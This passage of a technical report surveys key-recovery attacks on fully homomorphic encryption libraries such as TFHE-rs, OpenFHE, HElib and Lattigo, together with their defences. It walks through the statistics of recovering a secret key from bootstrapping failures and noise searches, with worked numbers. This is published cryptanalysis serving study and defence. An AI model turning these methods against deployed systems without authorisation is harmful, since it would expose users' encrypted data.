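Bootstrapping after every operation, including additions, avoids the impossibility result without limiting the number of additions. It resets the noise before copies of the same error can accumulate, which prevents both the doubling attack and the threshold search. The failure probability of bootstrapping must still be negligible. For one set of TFHE parameters, Checri and colleagues found that reducing this probability from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ increased the time for each bootstrapping from 40 to 60 milliseconds. Most users of BFV and BGV avoid bootstrapping where they can, so a noise limit is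 usually more practical for them.

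## Key recovery from bootstrapping failures in TFHE and FHEW

TFHE and its predecessor FHEW normally bootstrap after every logic gate, so an attacker cannot build up noise by adding a ciphertext to itself. Very rarely, however, a bootstrapping returns an encryption of the wrong bit. Cheon and colleagues devised the attack with AND and OR gates, which uses such failures to learn one encrypted message. They also found that a few hundred failures are enough to compute the whole secret key.

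The leak comes from a rounding step at the start of bootstrapping. Anyone with the ciphertext can calculate the rounding errors, but whether they cause a failure depends on the key.

### The four steps of a bootstrapping

The secret key in TFHE is usually a list of n bits, with n between 700 and 850. A ciphertext has the form (a, b) as before. The evaluator refreshes it in four steps.

1. The modulus switch scales every number in the ciphertext down from the modulus q, typically 2³² or 2⁶⁴, to the much smaller modulus 2N, and rounds it to a whole number. N is the number of coefficients in the polynomials of the next step, for instance 512 or 2,048.
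2. Blind rotation looks up the new message in a table. The evaluator writes the table as the coefficients of a polynomial and multiplies it by a power of X, which shifts the coefficients along. The right shift is the decrypted value b − a·s, which the evaluator doesn't know. It therefore performs the shift in n small steps, each controlled by an encrypted key bit from the evaluation key. Because Xᴺ = −1, the shifts repeat after 2N places, so the ciphertext has to be in whole numbers modulo 2N.
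3. Extraction takes the coefficient that has moved to the front and turns it into an ordinary LWE ciphertext, under a longer key.
4. The key switch uses more public material to convert this ciphertext back to the original n-bit key.

Some parameter sets put the key switch first, which makes no difference to the attack. FHEW uses a different method for the blind rotation but also needs a modulus switch before it. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Bernard, Joye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modulus switch adds more noise than any other step and causes most failures.

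### Rounding errors that anyone can compute

Let q = 1000, and let the modulus switch drop the last digit, so that the new modulus is 100. The scaling factor Δ is 50 before the switch and 5 after it. The key is (1, 0, 1, 1). The ciphertext in this example encrypts 3 with a noise of −15:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 416 | 273 | 537 | 826 | 914 |
| After the switch | 42 | 27 | 54 | 83 | 91 |
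| Rounding error | +4 | −3 | +3 | +4 | −4 |

(The last row gives the new number times 10, minus the old one.)

Before the switch, decryption computes 914 − 1779, which is 135 modulo 1000. The nearest multiple of 50 is 150, so the message is 3. After the switch, it computes 91 − 179, which is 12 modulo 100. The nearest multiple of 5 is 10, so the message is now 2. Blind rotation looks up the table entry for 2, and the evaluator gets a low-noise encryption of the wrong value.

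The original noise of −15 was within the limit of 25. Rounding added

−4 − (1·4 + 0·(−3) + 1·3 + 1·4) = −15,

which brought the total to −30. Bernard and colleagues call this added error the drift, and the list of rounding errors the drift vector. If αᵢ is the rounding error in aᵢ and β the one in b, the drift is β − (α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ).

The attacker can fill in the whole table without the secret key. An attacker who doesn't already have the ciphertext that entered the modulus switch can usually recompute it with the evaluation key. The attacker also learns from the released result, which was 2 instead of 3, that the total error was large and negative. The rounding errors at the positions where the secret key has a 1 were therefore probably positive. In the example, they were 4, 3 and 4. The rounding error at the position with a 0 was −3 and didn't affect the total.

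### Averaging over failures

A single failure gives little information about any one key bit, because a rounding error of +4 is common at either kind of position. The two kinds of position differ in their average rounding error over many failures.

Suppose the key has h ones. The drift then depends on h + 1 rounding errors, one for each of these positions and one for b. They are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose a failure occurs when

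(sum of αᵢ over positions with sᵢ = 1) − β = d.

The h + 1 terms are interchangeable, so each contributes d/(h + 1) on average. The rounding errors at positions with sᵢ = 0 do not affect the failure, so they still average 0. The attacker therefore averages the drift vectors from all its failures, after reversing the sign of each vector from a failure in which the result was too high. Entries of the average near d/(h + 1) correspond to key bits of 1, and entries near 0 correspond to key bits of 0.

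The size of the gap follows from the failure rate. Bernard and colleagues list an older TFHE-rs setting for Boolean gates with n = 722 and a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. For a bell-shaped error, this means that a failure needs a drift of about 7.15 standard deviations. With h = 361, each position with a 1 is then shifted by

7.15/√362 ≈ 0.38

standard deviations of a single rounding error. After 256 failures, the random scatter in each average has fallen to 1/√256, or about 0.06. An attacker who draws the line halfway between 0 and 0.38 is then three times the scatter away from either value and misreads about one bit in 750. That leaves roughly one wrong bit in the whole key, which it can find by flipping each bit in turn and trying to decrypt a few messages it knows.

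This calculation ignores the noise in the ciphertext before rounding, which is small by comparison at these settings. It also shows that rarer failures are more informative, because the drift must be more extreme to cause them, which widens the gap between the two averages.

### What Cheon and colleagues ran and what they simulated

When Cheon and colleagues studied TFHE-rs, its default failure probability was about 2⁻⁴⁰. Observing a single failure would have taken about 300 years of computing on one thread, so they tested the attack in two ways.

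They ran the attack with weakened parameters and recovered 597 of 600 key bits from a million samples. An attacker could find the three wrong bits by search, since there are only about 36 million ways to choose three positions out of 600, and could start with the bits whose averages fall closest to the dividing line.

For the default parameters, they simulated the failures instead of waiting for them. Fewer than 256 simulated failures were enough to recover the full key, which agrees with the estimate above. The simulation supports the statistical step from failed ciphertexts to the key. It does not measure how often real failures occur at the default settings, which still depends on an estimate of the noise.

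At 300 years per failure, 256 failures would take about 77,000 years on one thread, or a year and a half on 50,000 threads. This is a lot of computation, but far less than 128-bit security is supposed to require. The attacker can also run the gates in any order and on any number of machines, so the work is easy to split.

The attacker has to run about a trillion gates to find one failure, but it can again use OR gates to merge results that should all be 0, so it doesn't need a separate decryption for each gate. If the merged bit decrypts to 1, the attacker splits the batch in half, finds which half contains the failure, and repeats until it has found the gate responsible. This search takes about 40 more decryptions for a trillion gates, and recovering the whole key takes around 10,000. To block the attack by limiting releases, the key holder would have to set the limit well below 10,000.

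### Choosing a ciphertext that rounds well

The obvious defence is to choose parameters with a lower failure probability. For a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, the limit has to be 13.11 standard deviations away instead of 7.15. The standard deviation of the drift is proportional to √n/N. The number of key bits n cannot shrink much without weakening the encryption, and N has to be a power of two, so the smallest possible increase doubles the size of the polynomials in blind rotation. Other adjustments are finer but also slow the computation, as in the measurement by Checri and colleagues, where bootstrapping became 50 percent slower.

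Bernard and colleagues found a more efficient defense that relies on the same fact as the attack, namely that the drift vector is public. The evaluator can therefore compute it too, and can reject a ciphertext whose rounding errors look dangerous. The evaluator then adds an encryption of 0, which changes all the numbers in the ciphertext but not the message, and tries again. The evaluation key can include a supply of such encryptions.

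The evaluator doesn't know the key, so it asks what the drift would be for a random one. If each key bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the drift has the average

μ = β − ½(α₁ + … + αₙ)

and the variance

σ² = ¼(α₁² + … + αₙ²).

The evaluator accepts the ciphertext if |μ| + rσ is at most T, where T is the largest drift the parameters allow and r is the number of standard deviations needed for the desired failure probability.

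In the example, μ was −8 and σ was about 3.5. Suppose the evaluator adds an encryption of 0 with a = (305, 118, 764, 251), b = 322 and noise 2. The sum is ((721, 391, 301, 77), 236). Its rounding errors are −1, −1, −1 and +3 for a and +4 for b, so μ is 4 and σ is about 1.7. With r = 2 and T = 10, the evaluator would reject the first ciphertext, whose |μ| + rσ is about 15.1, and accept the second, whose |μ| + rσ is about 7.5. After the switch, the second ciphertext decrypts to 24 − 110, or 14 modulo 100, which rounds to the correct message, 3.

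The test roughly doubles the exponent of the failure probability. Half the variance of the drift comes from the sum of the rounding errors, which the evaluator can see, and half comes from the unknown key. The evaluator removes about half the variance by accepting only ciphertexts in which the visible part is close to 0, and the exponent in the tail of a bell curve is inversely proportional to the variance.

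Bernard and colleagues calculated the effect on four sets of TFHE-rs parameters:

| Messages | n | Usual modulus switch | About 50 attempts per ciphertext | About 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean (older set) | 722 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁹ | 2⁻⁸³ |
| 4-bit (older set) | 761 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁹ | 2⁻⁸³ |
| Boolean | 739 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻¹²⁹ | 2⁻¹³⁵ |
| 4-bit | 834 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹³⁴ |

Making twenty times as many attempts improves the result by only four to six bits, so there is little reason to go far beyond 50. Each attempt requires a modulus switch, which takes about 1/150,000 as long as the blind rotation that follows, so 50 attempts add only about 0.03 percent to the running time.

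A stricter test assumes the worst possible key instead of a random one. A ciphertext that passes it is certain to have a drift below T, but for the same T far fewer ciphertexts pass. Bernard and colleagues consider the probabilistic test more practical.

The probabilities in the table come from a model of the noise, because nobody can run 2¹²⁸ bootstrappings and count the failures. Bernard and colleagues compared the model with a million random drift vectors for each parameter set. For several vectors that passed the test, they also computed the drift under 65,536 random keys. The measured distributions closely matched the predicted bell curves, but samples of this size cannot directly test the predictions for events 13 standard deviations from the centre. *Concrete Estimation of Correctness and IND-CPA-D Security for FHE* (2026) addresses this gap with rare-event simulation, a family of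 methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Ballandras, Orfila and Tap, who wrote it, all work at Zama, as do Bernard and colleagues, so the company that sells the library has also done much of the checking.

The low failure probability applies only if the evaluator bootstraps before the noise gets too large. Bernard and colleagues exclude computations that multiply a ciphertext by a large number without bootstrapping in time. A library that allows long chains of additions between bootstrappings is therefore still vulnerable to the threshold search that Checri and colleagues ran against TFHElib, regardless of how it switches modulus.

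### Default failure probabilities in 2026

The TFHE-rs developers have lowered the library's default failure probability twice since the attack. An older version of Zama's *Security and cryptography* page gives it as 2⁻⁴⁰ and says the developers chose that value with IND-CPA in mind. They lowered it to 2⁻⁶⁴ in September 2024 and to below 2⁻¹²⁸ in version 1.0, released in February 2025. Zama says the second change did not reduce performance.

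That is still the default in 2026. According to the documentation of Zama's *tfhe 1.7.0*, the parameters in the library's high-level interface have a failure probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, are meant for IND-CPA-D security, and rely on the drift technique. Developers who need only IND-CPA can switch to other parameters for what the documentation calls "slightly better performance". The library does not yet protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power consumption, so the guarantee covers only what the decrypted values reveal.

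A developer still has to check which parameters a program uses. The documentation of Zama's *tfhe 1.6.0* describes two parameter sets for the library's separate Boolean interface, which trade running time against error probability. According to one version of Zama's documentation, the GPU code still has a different default error probability, which the developers plan to update soon. A 2026 poster by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, *Let's Talk*, presents IND-CPA-D security as the default for the library as a whole.

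Hardware can also change the failure probability. Optalysys, which is developing a TFHE accelerator on programmable chips, found that the standard TFHE-rs parameters for ordinary processors gave a failure probability above 2⁻¹²⁸ on its device. The device's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic Zama chose the parameters for, so Optalysys had to select new ones.

OpenFHE supports a comparable failure probability for CKKS. One step of CKKS bootstrapping raises the modulus and then removes an overflow, and this can fail. In an answer on the project's forum, *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS*, the developers say that since version 1.4.0 the library has had a mode in which the probability of such a failure is below 2⁻¹²⁸. Users have to bound the ordinary noise of the computation separately. The figure doesn't apply to OpenFHE's FHEW and TFHE gates, which have their own parameter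 sets and fail for a different reason.

Some of the remaining slowdown may disappear as bootstrapping improves. One variant skips part of the blind rotation and ran between 1.75 and 8.28 times faster than traditional bootstrapping in its designers' benchmarks. It also changes the modulus switch, in this case to skip more of the work, and its designers say that it reduces the slowdown that comes with IND-CPA-D security.

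### Attackers who choose the encryption randomness

In the IND-CPA-D game, the challenger encrypts every message with honest randomness, but in a real public-key system, a participant encrypts its own inputs and can choose the random numbers itself. It could search for a ciphertext whose rounding errors are all large, which would make the probability of failure much higher than stated. Requiring a proof that each ciphertext is well formed doesn't prevent this, because a ciphertext with large rounding errors is still valid.

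Bernard and colleagues define a stronger game, sIND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may also submit a message together with the randomness for encrypting it. To show that it is strictly stronger, they construct an artificial scheme that encrypts the wrong bit whenever an extra random string is all zeros. Honest encryption almost never produces that string, but an attacker in this game can choose it.

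Deriving the noise from the participant's random string with a hash function does not help either, because the participant can try many strings and keep only the ciphertexts with the noise it wants. It needs about 2k attempts to collect k ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign, and the sum of those k ciphertexts is much noisier than the sum of k honestly generated ones.

The remedy is again to add an encryption of 0, this time to every input before the computation starts. If the added encryption is random enough, each input then looks like a fresh, honestly generated ciphertext, however the participant made it. For the public-key version of TFHE, Bernard and colleagues say this gives sIND-CPA-D security at the same level, as long as fresh ciphertexts always decrypt correctly and the noise other than the drift remains negligible even in the worst case.

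### Key recovery without bootstrapping failures

A negligible failure probability does not protect every kind of bootstrapping. Bootstrapping in BFV and BGV is slow, and Liu and Wang's *Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* makes it much faster by relaxing the usual requirement that it return the correct message for every input. This simplifies the bootstrapping circuit and lets the evaluator apply a function to the message during bootstrapping with no extra computation.

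*IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu, Wang and Fisch, 2025) then showed that an attacker can recover the secret key from every existing construction of this kind within 10 minutes, and from some within one minute. Like the attack by Cheon and colleagues, this one exploits the error from the modulus switch, but it works even when bootstrapping failures are negligible. By comparison, attacking TFHE-rs at its old settings takes tens of thousands of years of computing.

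This does not contradict Li and Micciancio's lemma, which requires the decrypted result to match the ideal one for every computation the attacker can request. A relaxed method guarantees this only for some inputs. Its failure probability can be negligible on those inputs while its behaviour on others depends on the rounding errors and the key. A developer who reads "failure probability below 2⁻¹²⁸" therefore also has to check which inputs the figure covers.

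Liu and colleagues propose a new modulus switch that adds essentially no running time. They report that, within the IND-CPA-D game, it stops their own attack and all earlier attacks based on modulus-switching errors. They also argue that this game may be too weak for some applications, even when the attacker only observes, and they extend it to a version with randomness, IND-CPA-DR.

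## Fixing the permitted computations in advance

A bound on noise or failure probability applies only to a particular set of computations and inputs, and several of the attacks described so far used computations or inputs outside that set. Alexandru and colleagues proposed making the set part of the definition of security. In their application-aware model, before key generation, the user declares what the key will be used for. The library chooses parameters for those computations, and the security claim covers only those.

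The main reason to fix the permitted computations in advance is efficiency. In the general IND-CPA-D game, the attacker can pick any circuit the parameters allow, so a scheme often needs impractically large parameters to be secure. Most applications run a circuit that is known in advance, and only the data changes.

### What the user declares

In this model, a computation is a circuit together with the set of inputs it may receive. An application is a set of computations with a short description. For instance, two numbers d and μ could describe all arithmetic circuits of depth at most d on inputs of size at most μ. Often the application contains a single computation, which the user runs many times on different data.

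The security game changes in two places. The attacker first names the application, and the challenger generates keys for it. The challenger then ends the game if the attacker requests a computation outside the application, or if the left or right inputs are outside the permitted set.

Alexandru and colleagues show that the earlier theorems still hold under these rules. An exact scheme that decrypts every declared computation correctly is IND-CPA-D secure for that application if and only if it is IND-CPA secure. For CKKS, the noise bound used in flooding has to hold only for the declared computations. For computations outside the application, they guarantee neither correct results nor security, and they warn that an attacker may recover the whole key.

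When computation proceeds in rounds, an application is a set of traces. A trace lists the encryptions, evaluations and decryptions in order, and records which earlier ciphertexts go into each evaluation. For example, a trace for adding three numbers might be "encrypt x₁, x₂ and x₃; add ciphertexts 1, 2 and 3; decrypt ciphertext 4". Using ciphertext 1 for all three inputs to the addition gives a different trace, even if the three numbers are equal.

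### Setting the parameters

The user first works without a secret key:

1. Choose provisional parameters, with an optimistically small N.
2. Run every declared computation on representative inputs and estimate the noise.
3. Adjust the parameters to fit that noise.
4. If the security level is now too low, increase N and go back to step 2.

The key holder then generates the real keys. Whoever encrypts the data checks that it is in the permitted range, because the evaluator sees only ciphertexts and cannot check this. The evaluator checks that the circuit is in the application. The key holder may also check the noise before releasing a result. If the parameters are right, this check should practically never fail, so Alexandru and colleagues treat a failure as a critical error.

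For a circuit of depth d, HElib's *CKKS security* suggests starting with a modulus of about 22(d + 1) bits and a ring dimension of about 750(d + 1), rounded up to a power of two. At depth 3, the modulus is about 88 bits and the ring dimension is 4,096. Each level reduces precision by 1 to 1.5 bits, so a developer who needs 20 bits in the result at depth 3 should encrypt with 23 to 24.5. The developer then runs the circuit on test data and increases the parameters until the library's warnings stop.

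### An example with BGV

Alexandru and colleagues illustrate the model with an attack on BGV that cryptographers had discussed by email in October 2020. In BGV, b = a·s + p·e + m (mod q), where p is the plaintext modulus. Let q = 101 and p = 5, and take an encryption of 0 with e = 2. Decryption computes b − a·s = 10 and reduces this modulo 5 to get 0.

The attacker adds up 81 copies, because 5 × 81 = 405, which is 1 modulo 101. The sum contains 81 × 10 = 810, which is 2 modulo 101, so it decrypts to the noise e = 2. This gives the attacker an exact equation for the key.

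Suppose the user must declare how many ciphertexts the evaluator may add. If messages run from 0 to 4 and e is at most 2, each ciphertext contributes up to 14. With q = 101, the total must not exceed 50, so the evaluator can add three ciphertexts. A user who declares 81 needs q to be at least 2,269, and the attack then needs at least 454 copies. In general, the attack needs more than q/p copies, which always exceeds the declared limit, so no valid declaration permits it. No q is large enough for unlimited additions, which agrees with the 2026 impossibility result.

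OpenFHE's BGV code describes an application with three numbers: the multiplicative depth, the maximum number of additions per level, and the maximum number of key switches per level. The description doesn't need bounds on the inputs, because BGV reduces every message modulo p. A CKKS description does need these bounds, which makes it harder to write one that is both short and accurate.

### Misuse or attack

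Alexandru and colleagues argue that, by this standard, several published attacks are "an incorrect use of the libraries rather than an attack on the FHE schemes." For instance, Guo and colleagues had OpenFHE estimate the noise for a sum of independent ciphertexts, then added copies of one ciphertext instead. Those who attacked BFV and BGV likewise used parameters meant for one computation to run another.

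Alexandru and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only worst-case noise estimates are safe. A worst-case bound for a sum of n ciphertexts also covers adding n copies of one ciphertext, but not a longer sum. Anyone who wants to add copies should declare that computation so the library can estimate its noise.

Guo and colleagues argue that the attacker chooses the messages and functions in the IND-CPA-D game, so a defence that depends on the server using only expected ones excludes part of the threat by assumption. They add that if the circuit is private, the key holder may not know the function. Alexandru and colleagues answer that private functions need a separate definition and different noise estimates.

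Whether a declaration rules out the attack with copies of one ciphertext depends on what counts as the same computation. Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge that the attack used the same circuit for the estimate and the real run, but they object that the input ciphertexts were different. This objection holds if the declaration is a trace. A looser declaration, such as the one with d and μ, permits both the sum of independent ciphertexts and the sum of copies. The attack would then be a valid computation, and an estimate based on independent ciphertexts would be wrong.

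Even counting additions can produce a wrong noise estimate. Stehlé reports that OpenFHE multiplied its noise bound by k for k additions. This is about right for adding k separate ciphertexts, but k successive doublings multiply the noise by 2ᵏ. For the 44 doublings in the attack on BFV, the estimated failure probability was about 2⁻²²⁷·⁵, although failure was certain. Stehlé calls this an error in the library. Alexandru and colleagues say that OpenFHE generates larger parameters when the user enters the number of additions, but a user could take that number to be either 44 or 2⁴⁴ for this computation.

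The misuse argument does not apply to TFHE-rs, because a user who accepted its old default failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ had not misused the library. That probability was too high for the scheme to count as correct, as Alexandru and colleagues themselves say. They recommend that libraries let users set it according to the size of the circuit, and OpenFHE has a tool for this.

An earlier, narrower view held that most applications were not at risk. In 2020, the PALISADE team wrote in OpenFHE's announcement of the first countermeasure that the problem arose only when users published results or shared them with someone they did not fully trust, and that exact schemes were unaffected. Stehlé cites Cheon and colleagues, who questioned that year why a client would publish a confidential result. Cheon later worked with Stehlé on the attacks against exact schemes, and the claim that those schemes are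 unaffected now holds only when their failure rates are negligible.

The abstract of the 2024 Black Alps conference talk *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes the field as divided over how to achieve IND-CPA-D security in practice. The mathematics is largely undisputed, but the theorems of Alexandru and colleagues are conditional, and someone must ensure the condition holds. Alexandru and colleagues assign this responsibility to the user, while admitting that no current design catches every invalid action and that parties who reliably follow the protocol are hard to find in practice. They suggest legal audits as a more practical alternative to cryptographic proofs of good behaviour, which often require too many resources.

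The tests by Checri and colleagues are a good argument for enforcement by the library. HElib's noise check stopped their threshold search against BGV without relying on users to declare anything correctly.

### What the libraries enforce

| Library and scheme | What the developer supplies | What the library does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFHE, CKKS (stronger mode) | A noise estimate from a trial run | Adds matching noise; stops if too little precision would remain |
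| OpenFHE, BGV | Depth, additions and key switches per level | Chooses parameters for these numbers |
| HElib, BGV | Parameters for the intended circuit | Tracks a noise bound for each ciphertext; refuses to decrypt above the limit |
| HElib, CKKS | Input precision and required accuracy | Tracks a noise bound; warns if the noise is too large or the added noise too small |

According to the documentation quoted in *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*, users of OpenFHE's stronger CKKS mode enter the noise estimate from the trial run before starting the real one. That number doesn't identify the circuit, so the library can't use it to check whether both runs used the same circuit. Alexandru and colleagues wrote in 2024 that homomorphic libraries typically make no such checks. They suggested that OpenFHE could at least check a BGV computation against its declared limits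 while the computation runs.

OpenFHE does check that at least 3 bits of precision remain. In the forum thread *Using NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT for CKKS in a multiparty setting*, a user reports an error because the noise estimate and the flooding together came to about 77 bits, above the limit of 56. This check prevents a useless answer, but an undeclared circuit with a low noise estimate would pass it.

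OpenFHE's security notes leave other precautions to the developer. The library's function for adding up the entries of an encrypted list can leave extra information in slots that were not meant to hold the result, and decrypting immediately afterwards releases that information. One remedy is to multiply the result by a list of zeros and ones that clears the unwanted slots before decrypting.

HElib's checks for CKKS are weaker than its checks for BGV. If the developer specifies an accuracy, the library adds only as much noise as that accuracy permits, and prints a warning if this is too little. HElib's guide says the procedure is adequate only when the attacker sees a few results. For D results, the guide recommends making the modulus roughly D times as long in bits, which would be impractical for even a hundred results. Under the flooding theorem, D results need only ½ log₂ D more bits than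 one result does.

Automatic checks matter more as libraries become easier to use. *ComputeFHE* (2026) describes a library, built on OpenFHE's encrypted gates, for developers without deep knowledge of homomorphic encryption. They write C-like code, and converting an encrypted variable to an ordinary one decrypts it automatically, so someone reading the program could easily miss the line that produces a result for release.

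### An interpreter as the declared circuit

If an application has only one computation, Alexandru and colleagues suggest storing its circuit with the evaluation key and giving the evaluator a function that runs only that circuit. Christiano's box could work this way, because its interpreter is fixed and the program is encrypted data.

An interpreter has to perform the same operations whatever the program does, since the evaluator cannot see which instruction comes next. Suppose it supports only addition and multiplication, and an encrypted bit c selects between them. In every step, the evaluator computes

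c·(x·y) + (1 − c)·(x + y).

With x = 3 and y = 4, the same circuit returns 3 × 4 = 12 if the encrypted bit c is 1 and 3 + 4 = 7 if c is 0. To read from memory, the evaluator similarly combines every cell with an encrypted selector that is 1 for the chosen cell and 0 for the others. *ComputeFHE* includes an arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic and logical operations, built from encrypted gates. A full interpreter would also need memory and instruction handling.

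The fixed interpreter also avoids the difficulty with private functions. The evaluator and key holder know the circuit, and the hidden program is one of its inputs, so the ordinary definition applies.

But the program now determines what the circuit does with its data. Suppose an instruction reads two memory cells and adds them. If the program selects different cells with independent noise, the errors partly cancel. If it selects the same cell twice, the noise from that cell doubles. The selectors are encrypted, so both cases have the same trace. A program could repeat the second case 44 times, storing the sum in the same cell after each step. This would carry out the doubling attack's additions inside the declared circuit, so it couldn't be called misuse. Unless the interpreter bootstraps between steps, its noise bound has to allow for every addition doubling the noise.

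The size of the values causes a similar problem in CKKS. Squaring a number x five times multiplies its original noise by 32x³¹, ignoring the noise that each new operation adds. This factor is close to zero for x = 0.5 but about 69 billion for x = 2. Trial runs on representative inputs do not help, because an untrusted program need not resemble the test programs. The people who supply new inputs can check their size, but nobody outside the encryption can check the program's memory from one round to the next. So the permitted inputs must include every state the program could reach, and the interpreter must keep values within the declared range.

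An exact scheme that works on single bits and bootstraps after every gate is a better fit. Both 0 and 1 are permitted inputs, and noise does not accumulate from one step to the next. The declaration then consists mainly of the circuit, the number of steps and the number of rounds. If a step takes 2²⁰ gates, a round has 2¹⁰ steps, and the key is used for 2¹⁰ rounds, there are 2⁴⁰ bootstrappings in total. If each fails with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for every possible input, the chance of any failure is at most 2⁻⁸⁸, even if the failures are not independent. With the old TFHE-rs default failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, one failure would be expected over the life of the key.

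The declaration has to include the number of rounds because it affects the security level as well as the noise. Alexandru and colleagues warn that a statistical security level of 60 bits for flooded CKKS may be acceptable for a few decryptions, but can lead to a total break if the same key is used for 2³⁰ evaluations. To run a box past the declared number of rounds, its operators need a new key, with parameters chosen for the additional rounds.

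## Decryption by several key holders

Christiano's commenters worried that a key holder might decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. The operators of a box can guard against this with threshold decryption, which divides the secret key among several people so that nobody can decrypt alone. Asharov, Jain and colleagues presented an early version in *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (2012). The participants jointly generate one public key, share the secret key, and later cooperate to decrypt.

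Dividing the key also puts more people in a position to attack it. Every participant needs the ciphertext to help decrypt it, and usually sees the result. A participant who can compute the whole key from these results can decrypt without the others.

### Shares and partial decryptions

In the first example in this report, q = 1000, Δ = 100, the key is (2, 5), and the ciphertext ((417, 268), 577) encrypts 4 with a noise of 3. Suppose three people hold random-looking shares that add up to the key modulo 1000. Each multiplies a = (417, 268) by their own share, adds some fresh noise, and sends the others the result, called a partial decryption:

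| Key holder | Share of the key | a times the share | Noise added | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (614, 92) | 694 | +6 | 700 |
| Second | (205, 731) | 393 | −9 | 384 |
| Third | (183, 182) | 87 | +4 | 91 |

The partial decryptions add up to 175 modulo 1000. Anyone can subtract this from 577 to get 402, which rounds to 4. *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Passelègue and Stehlé) describes these steps as the general design of threshold schemes.

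The added noise protects the shares. Without it, the first key holder would send 694, which would give the others an exact equation for that person's share. After a few more ciphertexts, they would have enough equations to solve for the share. The added noise also has to hide the noise already in the ciphertext, so it must be much larger than in the table.

In this version all three people must take part, so losing one share makes every output unreadable. With Shamir's secret sharing, any t of K key holders are enough. For t = 2, each number in the key is the height of a straight line f at x = 0, and the i-th key holder gets f(i). Any two of these values determine the line, but one alone gives no information about f(0). The first and second key holders combine their values as 2f(1) − f(2), which also doubles the first one's noise. The first and third need 3/2 of f(1), and a fraction can be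 a large number in modular arithmetic (3/2 is 50 modulo 97). Multiplying the noise by such a number could make the message unrecoverable, so designers choose the points carefully.

### Why an attack on the scheme carries over

With a single key, ciphertexts and results can sometimes be kept apart. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* describes clients who share one key and send encrypted data to a server over private channels. If the server never learns the result and no client colludes with it, IND-CPA is sufficient. Joint decryption removes this separation. As Checri and colleagues point out, any key holder who also knows the encrypted messages is in the position of an IND-CPA-D attacker.

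In the security game for threshold schemes, the attacker controls fewer than t key holders and knows their shares. It can request encryptions, evaluations and decryptions much as in IND-CPA-D, and it also sees the partial decryptions. Passelègue and Stehlé note that with one key holder, this game is the same as IND-CPA-D.

For several key holders, a short proof shows that an attack on the underlying scheme still works. Suppose some attacker A wins IND-CPA-D against the ordinary scheme. A second attacker, B, can use A to win the threshold game:

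1. B passes A's encryption and evaluation requests to the challenger and returns the ciphertexts.
2. When A requests a decryption, B obtains the partial decryptions, combines them, and gives A the result.
3. B makes the same guess as A.

If joint key generation and joint decryption produce the same keys and values as the ordinary algorithms, A's view is the same as in its original game, so B wins exactly as often as A. B needs no secret share, so an outsider who saw the ciphertexts and partial decryptions could carry out the same attack. Dividing the key therefore cannot fix a scheme that lacks IND-CPA-D security.

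The proof applies only if joint decryption returns the same result as ordinary decryption. Noise in the partial decryptions can make the two results differ, which is why it is the main defence for threshold BFV, BGV and CKKS.

### How much noise each key holder must add

Checri and colleagues analyzed the design behind Lattigo, in which all K key holders must take part in decryption. Its security proof requires each of them to add noise with a standard deviation 2^(λ/2) times that of the noise in the ciphertext, where λ is the security level. For λ = 128, the factor is 2⁶⁴. Each key holder has to add the full amount because the other K − 1 may collude and subtract their own noise, leaving only one key holder's noise to hide the noise in the ciphertext.

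This rule, like the flooding formula for a single key holder, depends on a correct figure for the noise in the ciphertext.

Lattigo did not enforce the rule. Versions up to 4 allowed key holders to add no noise at all, and the threshold search described earlier then worked without changes. Version 5 had a default standard deviation of 3.2. Checri and colleagues ran the search against five key holders with this default, N = 4,096 and a 101-bit modulus:

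| | One key holder, no added noise | Five key holders, default noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertexts examined | 9,814 | 11,595 |
| Decryptions | 1,071,497 | 1,137,984 |
| Time | 6 min 40 s | 18 min 20 s |

The added noise sometimes prevented the search from determining a ciphertext's noise, but it never led to a wrong value. Part of the extra time came from joint decryption, which is slower.

Some of Lattigo's examples suggested adding noise with a standard deviation of 2³⁰, which is still too little. An attacker can use repeated doubling to find ciphertexts whose noise is exactly 0 in one coefficient. The added noise does not interfere with this test, because with the settings above it has to reach about 2⁸⁴ to cause a wrong result, and the probability of that is below 3.1 × 10⁻³³. Checri and colleagues found 13 ciphertexts with such a zero among 600. At that rate, an attacker would need about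 190,000 ciphertexts to collect 4,096 equations, and they consider collecting that many entirely practical.

### The cost for BFV and CKKS

In BFV, the modulus has to be large enough for the result to survive the added noise. With K key holders and ciphertext noise of standard deviation B, the total variance is

B²(1 + K·2^λ).

The number of key holders matters little, since going from one to five adds only about 1.2 bits to the standard deviation. Checri and colleagues calculated the parameters OpenFHE would need for five key holders, 128-bit security and a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and measured the slowdown compared with the usual settings:

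| Depth | Required q (bits) and N | Multiplication time compared with usual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153; 8,192 | 1.28 times |
| 3 | 258; 16,384 | 3.22 times |
| 4 | 310; 16,384 | 1.45 times |
| 7 | 483; 32,768 | 3.99 times |
| 9 | 591; 32,768 | 4.30 times |

At most depths this is only slightly slower than blocking noisy ciphertexts with a single key holder. But at depth 7 the longer modulus forces N to double, and a multiplication takes 3.99 times as long as usual instead of 1.66 times.

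CKKS does not round away the added noise, so the noise remains in the result. At λ = 128 with five key holders, it covers about 65 more bits than the original noise did. Checri and colleagues conclude that results on 64-bit data would be unusable and that CKKS loses much of its appeal for threshold decryption.

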